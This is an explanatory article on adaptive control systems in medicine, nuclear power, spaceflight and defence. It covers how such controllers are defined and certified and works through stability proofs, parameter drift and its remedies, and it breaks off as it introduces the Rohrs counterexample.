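# Adaptive control in medicine, nuclear power, space and military systems: the reasons for it and the open questions about its safety

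## What counts as an adaptive control system

Adaptive control is the branch of control engineering that deals with controllers that change their own settings while they run, in response to how the thing they control has behaved. Most controllers keep the rules and settings they were released with. A controller is a device or program that steers something physical towards a desired state. It may set the flow of an insulin pump, the position of a reactor's control rods or the angle of an aircraft's elevator. Engineers call the thing under control the plant, even when it is a patient's blood glucose.

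Adaptive control grew out of autopilot design in the 1950s, when fast new aircraft flew in a wider range of conditions than one set of controller settings could handle. Engineers and researchers in medicine, nuclear power, spaceflight and defence have since explored it for similar reasons, because patients, reactors, rockets and damaged aircraft do not behave as one fixed design assumes. The problem is that a controller that changes after release differs somewhat from the one that was tested.

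### The feedback loop and the adaptation loop

Ordinary feedback control repeats a short cycle. A sensor measures the plant, the controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator such as a heater, valve or motor acts to shrink the difference. In the simplest version the action is proportional to the error:

u = K × e

Here e is the error, or the difference between target and measurement, u is the command to the actuator, and K is the gain, which sets how large a command the controller sends for a given error. The designer picks K from a model of the plant. If K is too low, the response is slow, and if it is too high, the plant overshoots and may swing back and forth.

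Now suppose that damage halves the force an aircraft's elevator produces per degree of movement. K would have to double to restore the old response. The feedback loop still measures, compares and acts, but it uses the old K because nothing in the loop adjusts it.

The textbook *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) describes the remedy as another loop on top of the ordinary feedback loop. This adaptation loop measures how well the control system is performing, compares the result with the performance the designer wanted, and changes the controller's settings to reduce the difference. The feedback loop corrects for a gust of wind that disturbs the aircraft, while the adaptation loop corrects for damage that changes how the aircraft responds to its controls. The adaptation loop is usually slower, because it takes more than one response to tell a badly tuned controller from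 a passing gust.

An early version came from Whitaker and colleagues in 1958, and engineers still call it the MIT rule. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, give it as:

dθ/dt = −k × e × ∂e/∂θ

In this equation, θ is the controller setting being adjusted, and e is the gap between the plant's output and that of an ideal reference model. The term ∂e/∂θ is how much that gap changes when the setting changes, and k sets the speed of adaptation. If the gap is positive and a higher θ would widen it, the rule lowers θ. The rule can become unstable, a problem studied in later work, but Annaswamy and Fradkov find its central idea in every adaptive method since.

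Robust control can also cope with a changing plant, but it does so with a single fixed controller designed to work tolerably across a whole family of plants. Landau and colleagues compared robust and adaptive control in a simulation in which the plant's natural frequency, the rate at which it swings when disturbed, dropped from 1 to 0.6 radians per second partway through. A conventional fixed controller, tuned for the original plant, performed badly after the change. A robust one was slightly slower at the outset but stayed acceptable throughout. When they added adaptation to the conventional controller, it recovered its original performance after a transitional period, but a small high-frequency oscillation remained because the adaptation relied on a model simpler than the plant. Filtering removed the oscillation but made adaptation somewhat slower. They advise doing the robust design first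 and then adding adaptation. They do not count the robust controller as adaptive, however well it copes, because nothing measures its performance and uses the result to adjust its settings.

### Two definitions

Engineers have disagreed about what "adaptive" means since they began using the word. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the first engineering definition to 1957, when Drenick and Shahbender described a system that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Many competing definitions followed within two years. Two much later definitions matter more for safety because they came from attempts to work out how to approve such systems for use.

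*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), which reports on work by NASA and Honeywell for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, defines an adaptive system as one that changes its behaviour through an active feedback process, to achieve a goal when the system or its environment changes. The word "active" excludes a controller that picks its settings from a table according to airspeed and temperature, because it only retrieves answers that engineers worked out beforehand. An adaptive system in effect continues the design work in service by adjusting a parameter, measuring the effect on performance, and adjusting again.

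Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues (2007), in *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software*, define adaptive systems from the viewpoint of someone who has to vouch for them. A system is adaptive if its behaviour cannot be predicted from its initial software design, its current and recent inputs, and the state of its hardware, including any failures. They concede that there is no hard boundary. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, uses a looser definition that includes any system able to change its behaviour at runtime. That is too broad to be of much use here, because it would include a controller that merely switches between prepared settings.

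The FAA/NASA definition concerns the mechanism and the York definition concerns what an outsider can foresee. Applied to five cases, they mostly agree.

| Case | Does active feedback change its settings in use? | Is it predictable from design, recent inputs and hardware state? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes |
| Gain-scheduled autopilot | No, they come from a table | Yes |
| Neural network, trained and then frozen | No, only during development | Yes, if the trained network counts as part of the design |
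| Insulin pump that re-estimates its user's needs | Yes, at intervals | No |
| Controller that keeps learning in flight | Yes | No |

A thermostat responds to its surroundings, and in everyday speech one might say it adapts to them. Alexander and colleagues don't count a similar case, a controller that reacts to air pressure, as adaptive, because an engineer can state before operation what it will do. The thermostat also shows why their definition has to mention recent inputs. Many thermostats switch the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one, so between the two, whether the heater is on depends on which limit the room crossed last. Some fixed controllers use a longer history, adding up the error over time. In a well-tuned loop the influence of an old error soon fades, whereas the settings of an adaptive controller can carry the effects of last month's flights. Alexander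 and colleagues set no limit on how old a "recent" input can be, and the difference is one of degree.

Gain scheduling is the technique most commonly mistaken for adaptive control. In a gain-scheduled autopilot, as Jacklin (2008) explains in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, designers work out sets of gains for a finite number of flight conditions and aircraft configurations, and the flight computer selects the set that matches current conditions such as airspeed and altitude. At any one condition, the autopilot is an ordinary fixed controller that engineers can test there. Jacklin describes this as a partial form of adaptation. Landau and colleagues call it "open-loop" adaptive control, meaning that the system doesn't check whether the new settings helped. If damage changes how the aircraft behaves at a given airspeed, the computer still selects the gains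 designed for the undamaged aircraft.

Some products with "adaptive" in their name fail the strict test in the same way. Adaptive cruise control usually measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and adjusts the car's speed by fixed rules, which is a plain feedback loop. A rate-adaptive pacemaker typically paces the heart faster when a sensor registers movement, along a response curve that a clinician has chosen. Such devices respond to changing conditions but do not necessarily change the rules they follow, so a product's name does not reliably show whether it raises the safety questions peculiar to adaptive control.

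**Frozen neural network.** A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes using examples. Wilkinson and colleagues describe one that the companies Goodrich and Barron Associates developed to measure fuel in flight. Because fuel tanks have awkward shapes, the usual method needs a very large look-up table to turn sensor signals into a fuel level. The developers instead generated examples from a detailed model of the fuel system, trained a network on them until its error fell below a threshold, and then fixed the weights, so the same sensor signals always produce the same fuel reading in service.

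Wilkinson and colleagues class a network whose weights are frozen after training as adaptive during development only. They treat it in flight much like any other fixed design, provided that the training data cover all the intended behaviour and the network does nothing strange between the points tested. The York definition gives the same result if the weights count as part of the initial design. But Alexander and colleagues also offer a broader definition, under which a system is adaptive if conventional safety arguments about it could mislead. A frozen network can meet this definition because it is still hard to understand, even though it does not change in service. An inspector may check every line of the program that runs the network and still not know what the learned weights will make it do.

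The FAA now distinguishes static "learned" AI from dynamic "learning" AI and wants different safety methods for each. Its roadmap, as quoted by Urban Air Mobility News, allows developers to assure the safety of a learned system as part of design and validation. The regulator worries that a learning system's later adaptation may weaken its original safety profile, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

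An insulin pump linked to a glucose sensor can run an ordinary feedback loop, giving more insulin as glucose rises. If every few days it also uses the recorded glucose to revise its estimate of how strongly the user responds to insulin, it has an adaptation loop as well. Because that loop runs only periodically, Wilkinson and colleagues would call the pump "partially adaptive". It also meets the York test, since two pumps of the same model with the same readings over the past few hours may deliver different doses if their earlier glucose records differ. If the pump instead looked up the dose for a new body weight typed in by the user, that would be closer to gain scheduling.

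The clearest case of an adaptive control system is a controller that keeps learning during flight. Alexander and colleagues give the example of an uncrewed aircraft whose neural network learns in operation to compensate for a damaged wing. This learning does not have to continue indefinitely. Landau and colleagues point out that if the plant (the system being controlled) is unknown but constant, the effect of adaptation fades as the controller's settings approach the right values. If the plant keeps changing unpredictably, adaptation has to continue most of the time.

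### Why "deterministic" is the wrong dividing line

An adaptive system can be deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same output from the same inputs and the same starting state. The MIT rule, for example, contains no element of chance. If it is run twice from the same starting settings on the same recording of sensor data, it produces the same settings both times. People often try to separate ordinary software from adaptive software by calling the ordinary kind deterministic, and Jacklin wrote in 2008 that adaptive flight controllers have a high degree of non-determinism, but this does not hold for adaptive systems in general.

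Ordinary software is not always deterministic either. Programs that run several tasks at once may carry them out in a different order each time and sometimes give different results, even though they do not learn. Carnegie Mellon University's *Testing in a Non-Deterministic World* (2016) lists multicore processors and virtual machines among the trends that make such defects more common, and points out that automated testing assumes deterministic behaviour. Wilkinson and colleagues considered both terms and dropped them from the rest of their study.

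One way to define an adaptive controller is by what engineers need to know to predict its performance. They can predict a conventional controller's performance, at least to some degree, from its configuration and environment, but for an adaptive controller they also need its learning history. Two aircraft that leave the factory with identical adaptive software may respond differently to the same gust a year later, because one of them has spent the year flying with a worn actuator. An engineer with both flight records could work out exactly why, but whoever approves the software before the first flight has no such records.

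### What adaptation does to checking before use

Engineers and regulators verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that the specification was the right one. A pump that delivers exactly the dose its specification calls for passes verification, but if that dose is wrong for the patient, the specification fails validation. Jacklin notes that incomplete or poorly defined requirements are the most common reason software fails validation.

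Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a product meets the rules for its intended use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence. According to Kelly and McDermid's *Safety Case Patterns*, it should explain why a system is safe enough to use under stated conditions. The practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases*, a review of research on the method.

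All of this assumes that engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it goes into operation, an assumption Wilkinson and colleagues state outright. Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015), in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, describe civil aviation certification in nearly the same words and see it as a serious barrier to adaptive control.

Adaptation makes a controller's behaviour harder to specify, predict and verify. Correct behaviour is hard to specify when the controller is meant to handle damage that nobody has listed in advance. Predicting its behaviour requires knowing its learning history, which does not yet exist. Testers can try every entry in a gain-scheduling table, but they cannot try every setting an adaptive controller might reach, because a learned setting can take any value within a range, and even a narrow range contains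 infinitely many values. Wilkinson and colleagues add that it may be difficult even to establish the correct test result for a setting the controller has learned on its own.

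## Why medicine, nuclear power, space and defence want controllers that adapt

Adaptation makes a controller much harder to check, so engineers need a good reason to use it. They nearly always cite variation in the plant. Ordinary feedback corrects for much of this variation, robust controllers tolerate more, and gain-scheduling tables cover changes that engineers can list beforehand and measure in use. That leaves changes that are too large for one fixed design and that engineers either can't list beforehand or can't measure in use. All four fields have some of these, though fewer than the enthusiasm for adaptive control might suggest.

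### Medicine

In medicine, the system being controlled is the patient's body, and patients respond differently to the same treatment. An insulin dose that suits one adult with type 1 diabetes could put another in hospital. A person's insulin needs also change within a day, with meals, exercise, illness and the hormones that raise many people's glucose around dawn.

Take an invented example. Two people both have a glucose level of 250 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and the target for both is 120. A simple controller works out the dose as:

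dose = (glucose − target) / fall per unit

One unit of insulin lowers the first person's glucose by 50, so lowering it by 130 takes 130 / 50 = 2.6 units. One unit lowers the second person's glucose by only 25, so the same drop takes 5.2 units.

If the doses were swapped, the second person would get 2.6 units, which would lower their glucose by 65 to 185. That is too high but not an emergency. The first would get 5.2 units, for a calculated fall of 260, which is more than all the glucose in their blood. Glucose would not actually fall that far, but the overdose would be dangerous well before glucose reached zero. Clinicians treat anything below 54 as seriously low, and severe lows can cause confusion, seizures and death.

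If both people must share a single setting, the designer might use the average and assume a fall of 37.5 per unit. The dose is then 3.47 units, which takes the first person to about 77, not far above the usual warning level of 70, and the second to about 163. Since a severe low can kill within hours and moderately high glucose does damage over years, a cautious designer would instead choose the setting that is safe for the more sensitive person, and the other person's glucose would be too high more of the time.

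Feedback helps here even without adaptation. If the controller keeps the cautious setting and doses the second person again at 185, it gives 1.3 units and glucose falls to about 153, then to about 136 after another round. Each dose removes half of the remaining error. But rapid-acting insulin takes roughly four hours to finish working, so three rounds take half a day, and by then the person has eaten again. Real pumps dose every few minutes and allow for insulin that is still active, but they can't remove insulin they have already delivered.

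An adaptive controller would use the first result to correct its setting. The second person's glucose fell by 65 after 2.6 units, or 25 per unit, so another 2.6 units should bring it to 120. But the first person could produce the same reading by eating an unrecorded snack that raised glucose by 65. The controller would then halve its estimate of how well insulin works in that person and deliver the 5.2-unit overdose the next time their glucose reached 250. Designers therefore tend to make the adaptation slow and limit how far the estimate can move.

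The best non-adaptive alternative is a closed-loop insulin pump with personal settings. For each patient, a clinician chooses a value for how far one unit of insulin lowers blood glucose, and revises it at appointments. Many patients have different values for different times of day, which is gain scheduling by time of day. An adaptive controller would also revise the values between appointments, and might make some appointments unnecessary.

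Anaesthetists face the same problem on a shorter timescale. Two patients of the same age and weight may need quite different amounts of propofol, a common anaesthetic, and both will need more while the surgeon is cutting than during less stimulating parts of the operation. Too little risks waking the patient, and too much depresses breathing and blood pressure. The established fixed method is target-controlled infusion, in which a pump calculates the flow of drug from a model of an average patient of that age and size, while the anaesthetist watches and changes the target. Supporters of adaptive control hope to fit the model to the individual patient during the operation, usually with a brain-wave monitor.

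In Parkinson's disease, stiffness and tremor come and go as each dose of medicine wears off. Deep brain stimulation treats them with electrical pulses from implanted electrodes, and a conventional stimulator stays at the strength a clinician set at the last visit. A strength that controls the symptoms at their worst may cause slurred speech or involuntary movements when they are mild. Manufacturers call a stimulator "adaptive" if it turns the current up and down in response to a brain signal, which they hope will give steadier relief with fewer side effects. But if the signal thresholds that trigger these changes stay where the clinician set them, this is ordinary feedback rather than adaptive control.

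### Nuclear power

A reactor's response to its control rods depends partly on how the reactor has been run. The response shifts over months as the fuel burns up. It also changes over hours, mainly because of xenon-135, a fission by-product that absorbs neutrons very strongly. Most xenon-135 forms when iodine-135, another by-product, decays with a half-life of about 6.6 hours. At steady power, neutrons and radioactive decay remove xenon as fast as it forms. When operators reduce power, fewer neutrons destroy xenon while the iodine already in the core keeps decaying, so xenon builds up for several hours before it declines. A rod position that holds power steady at one time may therefore not hold it steady several hours later.

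Changes in a reactor core's behaviour matter less in a large plant that runs at full power for months than in a reactor that has to follow demand. A single fixed controller for such a reactor has to be gentle enough to suit the core in all its conditions, so it will be sluggish in some of them. But nuclear engineers understand burn-up and xenon well and can calculate both in advance, so there is less reason for a controller to learn them in service than to learn how a new patient responds to insulin.

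Cost is a bigger part of the argument. In *Integration of Control Methods and Digital Twins for Advanced Nuclear Reactors*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, Al Rashdan, Farber and colleagues (2022) name staffing as one of the main drivers of cost for the current US fleet. A reactor of a few megawatts at a remote site earns far less from electricity than a large plant, too little to cover a large control-room staff. In the designs the report describes, one central control room would monitor several reactors at once. The University of Michigan's *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control* presents partial automation as a way to keep down the cost of reactors producing up to 20 megawatts of heat.

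Replacing staff requires automation, but not necessarily adaptation. In *Transformational Challenge Reactor Autonomous Control System Framework and Key Enabling Technologies*, Cetiner and Ramuhalli (2019) considered how Oak Ridge National Laboratory's planned reactor might run with little help from operators, and concluded that the best near-term approach was a finite state machine. This program is always in one of a fixed list of modes and moves between them only under listed conditions. It suits start-up and shutdown, which take a lot of labour but already follow written procedures, and engineers can test it with well-established mathematics. Cetiner and Ramuhalli left room for more complex decision-making in a higher layer, but didn't choose a method for it.

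The industry standard for moment-to-moment control of power is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which extends the simple rule u = K × e by also responding to the accumulated error and to how fast the error is changing. Model predictive control instead uses a model of the plant to work out the best sequence of actions, carries out the first, and then repeats the calculation. Majdi Radaideh, who led the Michigan work, argues that this repeated calculation makes model predictive control hard to run in real time, and that a controller produced by reinforcement learning, or trial and error in simulation, avoids the problem. His argument is about speed and performance, and a controller that learns in simulation and is then frozen does not adapt in service.

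Al Rashdan and colleagues want something closer to real adaptation. They accept that older control methods could meet the regulations, but not that these methods could deliver the autonomy that designers of advanced reactors hope for. Harsh conditions inside these reactors will often break sensors and other equipment, and there is little operating history from which to predict the consequences. They therefore propose a controller that can rely on a digital twin, a simulation of the plant that keeps updating itself from plant data. Retraining can keep control based on machine learning in step with the plant in the conditions its designers planned for, but they concede that it "would falter" in unexpected ones. They offer the digital twin partly as a remedy for this.

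For some emergencies, the best alternative to an adaptive controller is a design that needs no controller. Designers can shape a reactor so that natural convection carries away its heat after a loss of power. Al Rashdan and colleagues call this passive control, and engineers call a reactor that can cool itself this way "walk-away safe".

### Space

A rocket burns off most of its mass within minutes, while the remaining propellant sloshes in the tanks and the long, thin body bends. Engineers can measure the parts, shake the structure and test models in wind tunnels, but they can't reproduce the whole vehicle's flight on the ground, so the first launch is also the first full test of the equations the controller is based on.

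The autopilot designers of the 1950s had faced a similar problem. According to the control theorist Hovakimyan, their solutions included gain scheduling and self-adjusting controllers. Rocket engineers have mostly relied on gain scheduling, in which the gains change during the ascent. They also use generous margins for error and filters that keep the controller from exciting vibrations in the rocket's body. This works well if the predictions are roughly right. Adaptation is supposed to help if they are wrong by more than the margins allow, and it should do little on a normal flight.

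A radio message takes roughly 35 to 52 minutes to reach Jupiter, depending on where the planets are, so nobody on Earth can steer a spacecraft there through a sudden fault. Wood and Upadhyaya, in *An Approach to Autonomous Control for Space Nuclear Power Systems*, considered this problem for a reactor on the Jupiter Icy Moons Orbiter, a mission NASA studied but never flew. The reactor might have to run for a decade or more. Nobody could repair it or recalibrate its sensors, and limits on mass would leave little room for spares.

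On Earth, the main defence against serious trouble in a reactor is to shut it down at once, which engineers call a scram. The controller of a space reactor could not rely on this, because the reactor may have no means of restarting and the spacecraft may need its power at a particular moment for a manoeuvre. Wood and Upadhyaya therefore put completing the mission ahead of protecting the reactor, the reverse of the priority on Earth. They propose protective limits that reduce power rather than shut the reactor down, but they also want the spacecraft or mission control to be able to widen those limits or switch them off when power is critical. Adaptation is more attractive under these conditions because the controller has to deal with trouble while the reactor keeps running, but the controller's mistakes are also harder to recover from.

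Even so, much of Wood and Upadhyaya's design is not adaptive in the strict sense. In normal operation, the reactor's own physics would absorb small changes in demand, and fixed algorithms could handle changes of mode. If a component degraded, the software would diagnose the problem and, in many cases, apply adjustments or configurations that engineers had prepared before launch. Preparing responses in advance is the best non-adaptive alternative, and it covers every fault that engineers anticipated. Wood and Upadhyaya also include controllers that retune themselves, but they place real learning at the far end of a spectrum of autonomy that begins with plain automation.

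### Defence

Military vehicles change in ways their designers didn't plan. Crews bolt on armour or antennas, loads shift, and enemies shoot at them. They also stay in service for a long time. Solar Daily's *Enabling Military Systems to Adapt to the Unexpected* (2021) gives the example of the Humvee, which had a design life of 15 years and was being modernised to extend the fleet's average age beyond 37 years.

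The fullest statement of the military case is *Learning Introspective Control (LINC)* (2021), a call for proposals from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US armed forces. The call sought control systems for ground vehicles, ships, drone swarms and robots that could respond to events "not predicted at design time". One of its examples is a truck with a dish antenna on the back. The antenna shifts the centre of gravity and catches the wind, which can make the truck unstable enough to tip over, and a controller that chooses its gains from a table indexed by speed would not account for these effects.

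A system of the kind DARPA wants would work in a cycle:

1. It builds a model of the vehicle by recording how the vehicle responds to commands.
2. It keeps comparing the vehicle's actual behaviour with that model.
3. If the two differ enough to threaten stability, it switches to an updated control law, meaning a new rule for turning measurements into commands.
4. It recalculates what the vehicle can still do safely and passes this on to the operator, who may be a person or another computer.

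The last step matters because a driver who doesn't know that the truck has become top-heavy may ask for a turn that no control law can deliver. According to *LINC*, DARPA's public summary of the programme, the operator currently bears the burden of recovering from damage.

DARPA also criticised existing adaptive methods, including model reference adaptive control, which adjusts its settings until the plant behaves like a chosen ideal model. The call describes this method as slow and unable to account for sensor faults. If a sensor fails, the controller may adapt to the false reading and damage the vehicle. DARPA wanted its contractors to compare many sensors with one another, so that the system could distinguish a sensor fault from a fault in the vehicle itself. The call also accepts that any such system needs time to learn after start-up and after each major change. After a major change,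 the vehicle runs on outdated rules until the system has finished learning. The call makes the speed of learning a key measure of success.

The non-adaptive alternatives depend on what has changed. If a crew adds an antenna, a technician can retune the controller and test the truck, with a lower speed limit in the meantime. DARPA objects that custom fixes of this kind are often unavailable and need a skilled technician to install, and that official modifications can take months or years. For battle damage, which comes without warning, designers can duplicate vital parts, use a robust controller and prepare settings for particular failures, but all of these have limits. Kurd, Kelly and colleagues point out in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control* that engineers typically set bounds on safety-critical control functions to prevent hazards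 they already know about.

DARPA planned LINC as a 48-month programme in three phases, the first using a small tracked robot, the second something like a pick-up truck, and the third a military system. DARPA's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024) reported tests on army robots. It also invited readers to imagine half as many vehicle accidents, though this was a hope rather than a finding. By July 2024, Aurora Flight Sciences (2024), a Boeing company working on the programme, had moved into the second phase with a five-metre uncrewed boat. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Aurora Demonstrates AI-Enabled Control Systems for Enhanced Maritime Safety* (2026) reported a further demonstration in late 2025, and Aurora planned another for summer 2026. At that point LINC was still a research programme, using boats in place of the ships that might one day use it.

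### Three motives

Advocates of adaptive control tend to combine several reasons for it. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, gives four for aircraft and spacecraft: keeping a damaged vehicle controllable, coping with unknown or changing conditions, flying without a pilot, and adjusting to new missions. These are all reasonable aims, but they don't all affect safety in the same way, so it helps to sort the claims from medicine, nuclear power, space and defence by motive.

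| Field | Better performance | Lower cost or staffing | Survival of events nobody designed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Glucose closer to target, steadier anaesthesia, fewer side effects | Less clinical time spent on adjusting settings | Seldom the main claim |
| Nuclear power | Closer tracking of changing demand | Fewer operators, several reactors per control room | Coping with unfamiliar equipment failures |
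| Space | Steadier flight as the vehicle changes | Less supervision from the ground | Badly wrong predictions of a rocket's dynamics, faults beyond help from Earth |
| Defence | Fuller use of a modified vehicle | No long wait for custom fixes or official modifications | Battle damage |

Of the reasons for using adaptive control, only the ability to survive events that nobody designed for is itself a safety argument. If the aim is better performance, the safety case has to show separately that the adaptive controller does the job better without adding unacceptable hazards. The distinction is somewhat less clear in medicine, because better glucose control improves health and regulators can weigh that benefit against the risks. But an insulin pump could improve a patient's average glucose and still cause more episodes of dangerously low glucose, so the average alone can't show whether the pump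 is safe.

Saving money on staff gives even less support to a claim of safety. Cetiner and Ramuhalli argue that autonomous operation could make a reactor safer by speeding up decisions in abnormal situations, but warn that it could add risk if developers do it badly. A fixed program can also be fast, so the argument from speed supports automation in general rather than adaptation. Removing operators also removes people who might notice that the controller is wrong.

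The survival argument is a serious one, but it has to count the harm that adaptation might do on ordinary days. Suppose that p is the chance, per flight, of an event outside the design, s is the share of those events in which adaptation saves an aircraft that would otherwise be lost, and h is the chance per flight that adaptation causes a loss by itself. Adaptation makes flying safer overall only if:

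p × s > h

If such an event happens once in a million flights and adaptation saves half of the aircraft, adaptation does more harm than good if it causes more than one loss in two million flights. These numbers are invented, but in general, the rarer the emergency, the more reliable the adaptive controller has to be the rest of the time. A monitor that keeps adaptation off until something goes wrong would reduce h, provided that it seldom raises a false alarm.

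Adaptive control should also be compared with the best non-adaptive alternative. If a robust controller would have saved most of the same aircraft, s is small. s is also hard to measure, because test engineers can only stage the emergencies they think of. DARPA planned to keep the details of its final test courses from the contractors so that they couldn't train for them, but the courses could still test only what DARPA's own designers had thought of.

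## Mathematical proofs: what they guarantee and where they fail

A proof can cover all the settings that an adaptive controller might learn, which testing can't. Control theorists began looking for such proofs in the 1960s, after finding that the MIT rule could make a system unstable. Annaswamy and Fradkov attribute this especially to lag between measuring the error and adjusting the settings. The theorists turned to a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov developed in the 1890s. The method is to find a single number that measures how far the whole system is from where it should be, and to prove that this number never rises. In adaptive control, the designer can start from the proof and choose an adaptation rule that makes it succeed.

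### A proof for one variable

Take a plant with a single quantity x to control and a command u:

dx/dt = 3x + u

Left alone, x grows about twentyfold every second. The designer knows the form of the equation but not the number 3. The controller is u = −kx + r, where r is the instruction from the pilot or operator and k is the adjustable gain. The designer wants the plant to behave like an ideal model:

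dxm/dt = −2xm + r

With the controller in place, the plant follows dx/dt = (3 − k)x + r, which matches the ideal model if k = 5. A designer who doesn't know the 3 can't work out the 5, so the controller has to find a suitable gain in operation. Write e = x − xm for the tracking error, and adjust k by the rule:

dk/dt = g × e × x

Here g sets the speed of adaptation. If x is positive and higher than the model's value, k rises and pushes x down harder. Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's gives de/dt = −2e − (k − 5)x. Lyapunov's single number can then be:

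V = e²/2 + (k − 5)²/(2g)

V adds up the tracking error and the error in the gain, and it is zero only if both are zero. Its rate of change is:

dV/dt = −2e² − (k − 5)ex + (k − 5)ex = −2e²

The rule for k was chosen so that the two middle terms cancel. The unknown 5 appears in the proof but not in the rule, so the controller can work without it.

Since V can't rise, e and k stay within limits set by their starting values. If r is bounded, so is xm, and therefore so is x. The total of 2e² over all time can't exceed the starting value of V, and e's rate of change is bounded, so e must approach zero by Barbalat's lemma. The result holds for any starting point and any positive g.

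A bounded value can still be large. Suppose that r and xm are zero, x starts at 1 and k starts at 0. Then gx² + (k − 3)² stays constant, so x peaks when k reaches 3. The peak is about 1.4 with g = 10 and about 9.5 with g = 0.1. Both runs satisfy the theorem, but only the smaller peak might be tolerable in a patient or an aircraft.

The proof also assumes that the coefficient 3 stays constant, that the sensor is exact, and that u acts at once and in the expected direction. If damage reversed the control so that the plant became dx/dt = 3x − u, the same rule would raise k and drive x away from zero faster.

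### The gain need not be right

In the run with g = 10, the tracking error goes to zero but k ends at about 7.4. If the run starts from x = 0.1 and k = 3, k ends at about 3.3. The rule adjusts k only while x is nonzero, so k stays constant once x reaches zero.

k is guaranteed to reach 5 only if the signals keep varying enough to reveal the unknown, a condition called persistent excitation. For this plant, it means that for some length of time T and some positive number α, the integral of x² over every window of length T is at least α. A constant nonzero command is enough here, because x then settles at r/2 and the error can stay at zero only if k = 5. With two unknowns, a constant command is not enough, and the designer needs something like a sine wave.

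Boveiri, Mohajerin Esfahani and Khosravi (2025), in *Accelerating Adaptive Systems via Normalized Parameter Estimation Laws*, point out that persistent excitation is generally absent when the task is to hold a plant steady. Much of the control in medicine and nuclear power has this task, for example keeping glucose near a target or a reactor at constant power. An engineer can add excitation by deliberately disturbing the plant, but this makes the control worse while it lasts. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict, which he called "dual control", between probing the plant to learn about it and being cautious to keep it stable. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that machine-learning researchers call the same conflict exploration versus exploitation.

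A wrong gain is not dangerous in itself if the tracking is good. The trouble is that nothing holds the gain in place.

### How a constant push causes instability

Keep r and xm at zero, set g = 10, and add a steady disturbance of 1, such as a constant side wind:

dx/dt = (3 − k)x + 1

Now dV/dt = −2e² + e, which is positive whenever e lies between 0 and 0.5. For a given k, x settles near 1/(k − 3), which is inside that band for every k above 5. The rule therefore keeps raising k:

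dk/dt = 10x² ≈ 10/(k − 3)²

(k − 3)³ therefore grows by about 30 per second, which is an example of parameter drift. Because x is squared, k can only go up, so sensor noise that averages zero would also push it up.

In the designer's equations the drift looks harmless, even helpful, because a higher k holds x closer to zero. But real actuators take time to respond. Suppose that the command passes through two lags of 0.05 seconds each, which the designer left out. The behaviour of the loop at a fixed k then depends on the roots of:

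s³ + 37s² + 280s + 400(k − 3) = 0

The Routh–Hurwitz criterion, the standard test for such equations, shows that disturbances die away only if k is above 3 and 400(k − 3) is less than 37 × 280, which means k must be below 28.9. Starting from 5, k drifts to this upper limit in roughly 580 seconds.

| Time (seconds) | Gain k | Steady error | Further delay the loop could tolerate (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
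| 0 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 139 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 0.15 | 58 |
| 100 | 17.4 | 0.07 | 19 |
| 300 | 23.8 | 0.05 | 6 |
| 580 | 28.9 | 0.04 | 0 |

An operator who watched only the tracking error would see it improve right up to the limit. Past the limit, x starts to swing about 2.7 times a second with growing amplitude. Each swing raises k further, and because k can't fall, the loop can't become stable again.

### Three repairs and their costs

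Theorists worked out several remedies in the 1980s. The simplest, called projection, is to cap k. With a cap of 10, k stops rising after about 11 seconds and the error stays at about 0.14. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, proved that a suitable cap keeps every signal bounded for any bounded command, given a plant with one variable and a certain class of unmodelled dynamics. But the designer has to know more to choose that cap. If the plant's coefficient could be anything from −4 to 4, their conditions require a cap above 6, so that the controller can reach the gain it needs, and the two lags require one below about 25.6. If damage raised the coefficient to 12, a controller with a cap of 10 could never stabilise the plant.

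Leakage makes k decay slowly towards zero, for instance by subtracting 0.1k from dk/dt. In the example, k then settles at about 6.8 and the error at 0.26. But once the disturbance stops, leakage pulls k down even if its value was right, until k reaches 3, where control only just balances the plant's own growth. Even ignoring the lags, x then settles about 0.17 away from its target. One variant scales the leakage by the size of the tracking error, so that it fades when tracking is good.

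A dead zone switches adaptation off while the error is small. If k changes only when the error exceeds 0.2, drift stops at k = 8 after about four seconds. The controller then never corrects errors smaller than 0.2, and the designer has to know how large the disturbances can be. In the example, any constant disturbance above about 5.2 would still carry k past the stability limit.

With any of the three repairs, the error is no longer guaranteed to go to zero, at least when something disturbs the plant. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such changes to regularisation in machine learning, which makes the fit slightly worse but keeps the learned numbers from becoming extreme.

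### The Rohrs counterexample

The theorists of the 1970s had proved stability for much more general plants than the one above, and by the end of the decade adaptive control seemed to have a solid foundation. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, attacked it with a plant that was barely more complicated:

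y = 2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229) × u

Here s stands for d/dt. The first fraction is the designer's model, in which the output y follows dy/dt = −y + 2u. The second is an unmodelled, well-damped lag that delays slow signals by about 0.13 seconds. The ideal model was 3/(s + 3). The controller adjusted a gain on the output, starting from −0.65, and a gain on the command, starting from 1.14. The loop was stable at these starting values.

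Rohrs and colleagues simulated the system with different commands and disturbances:

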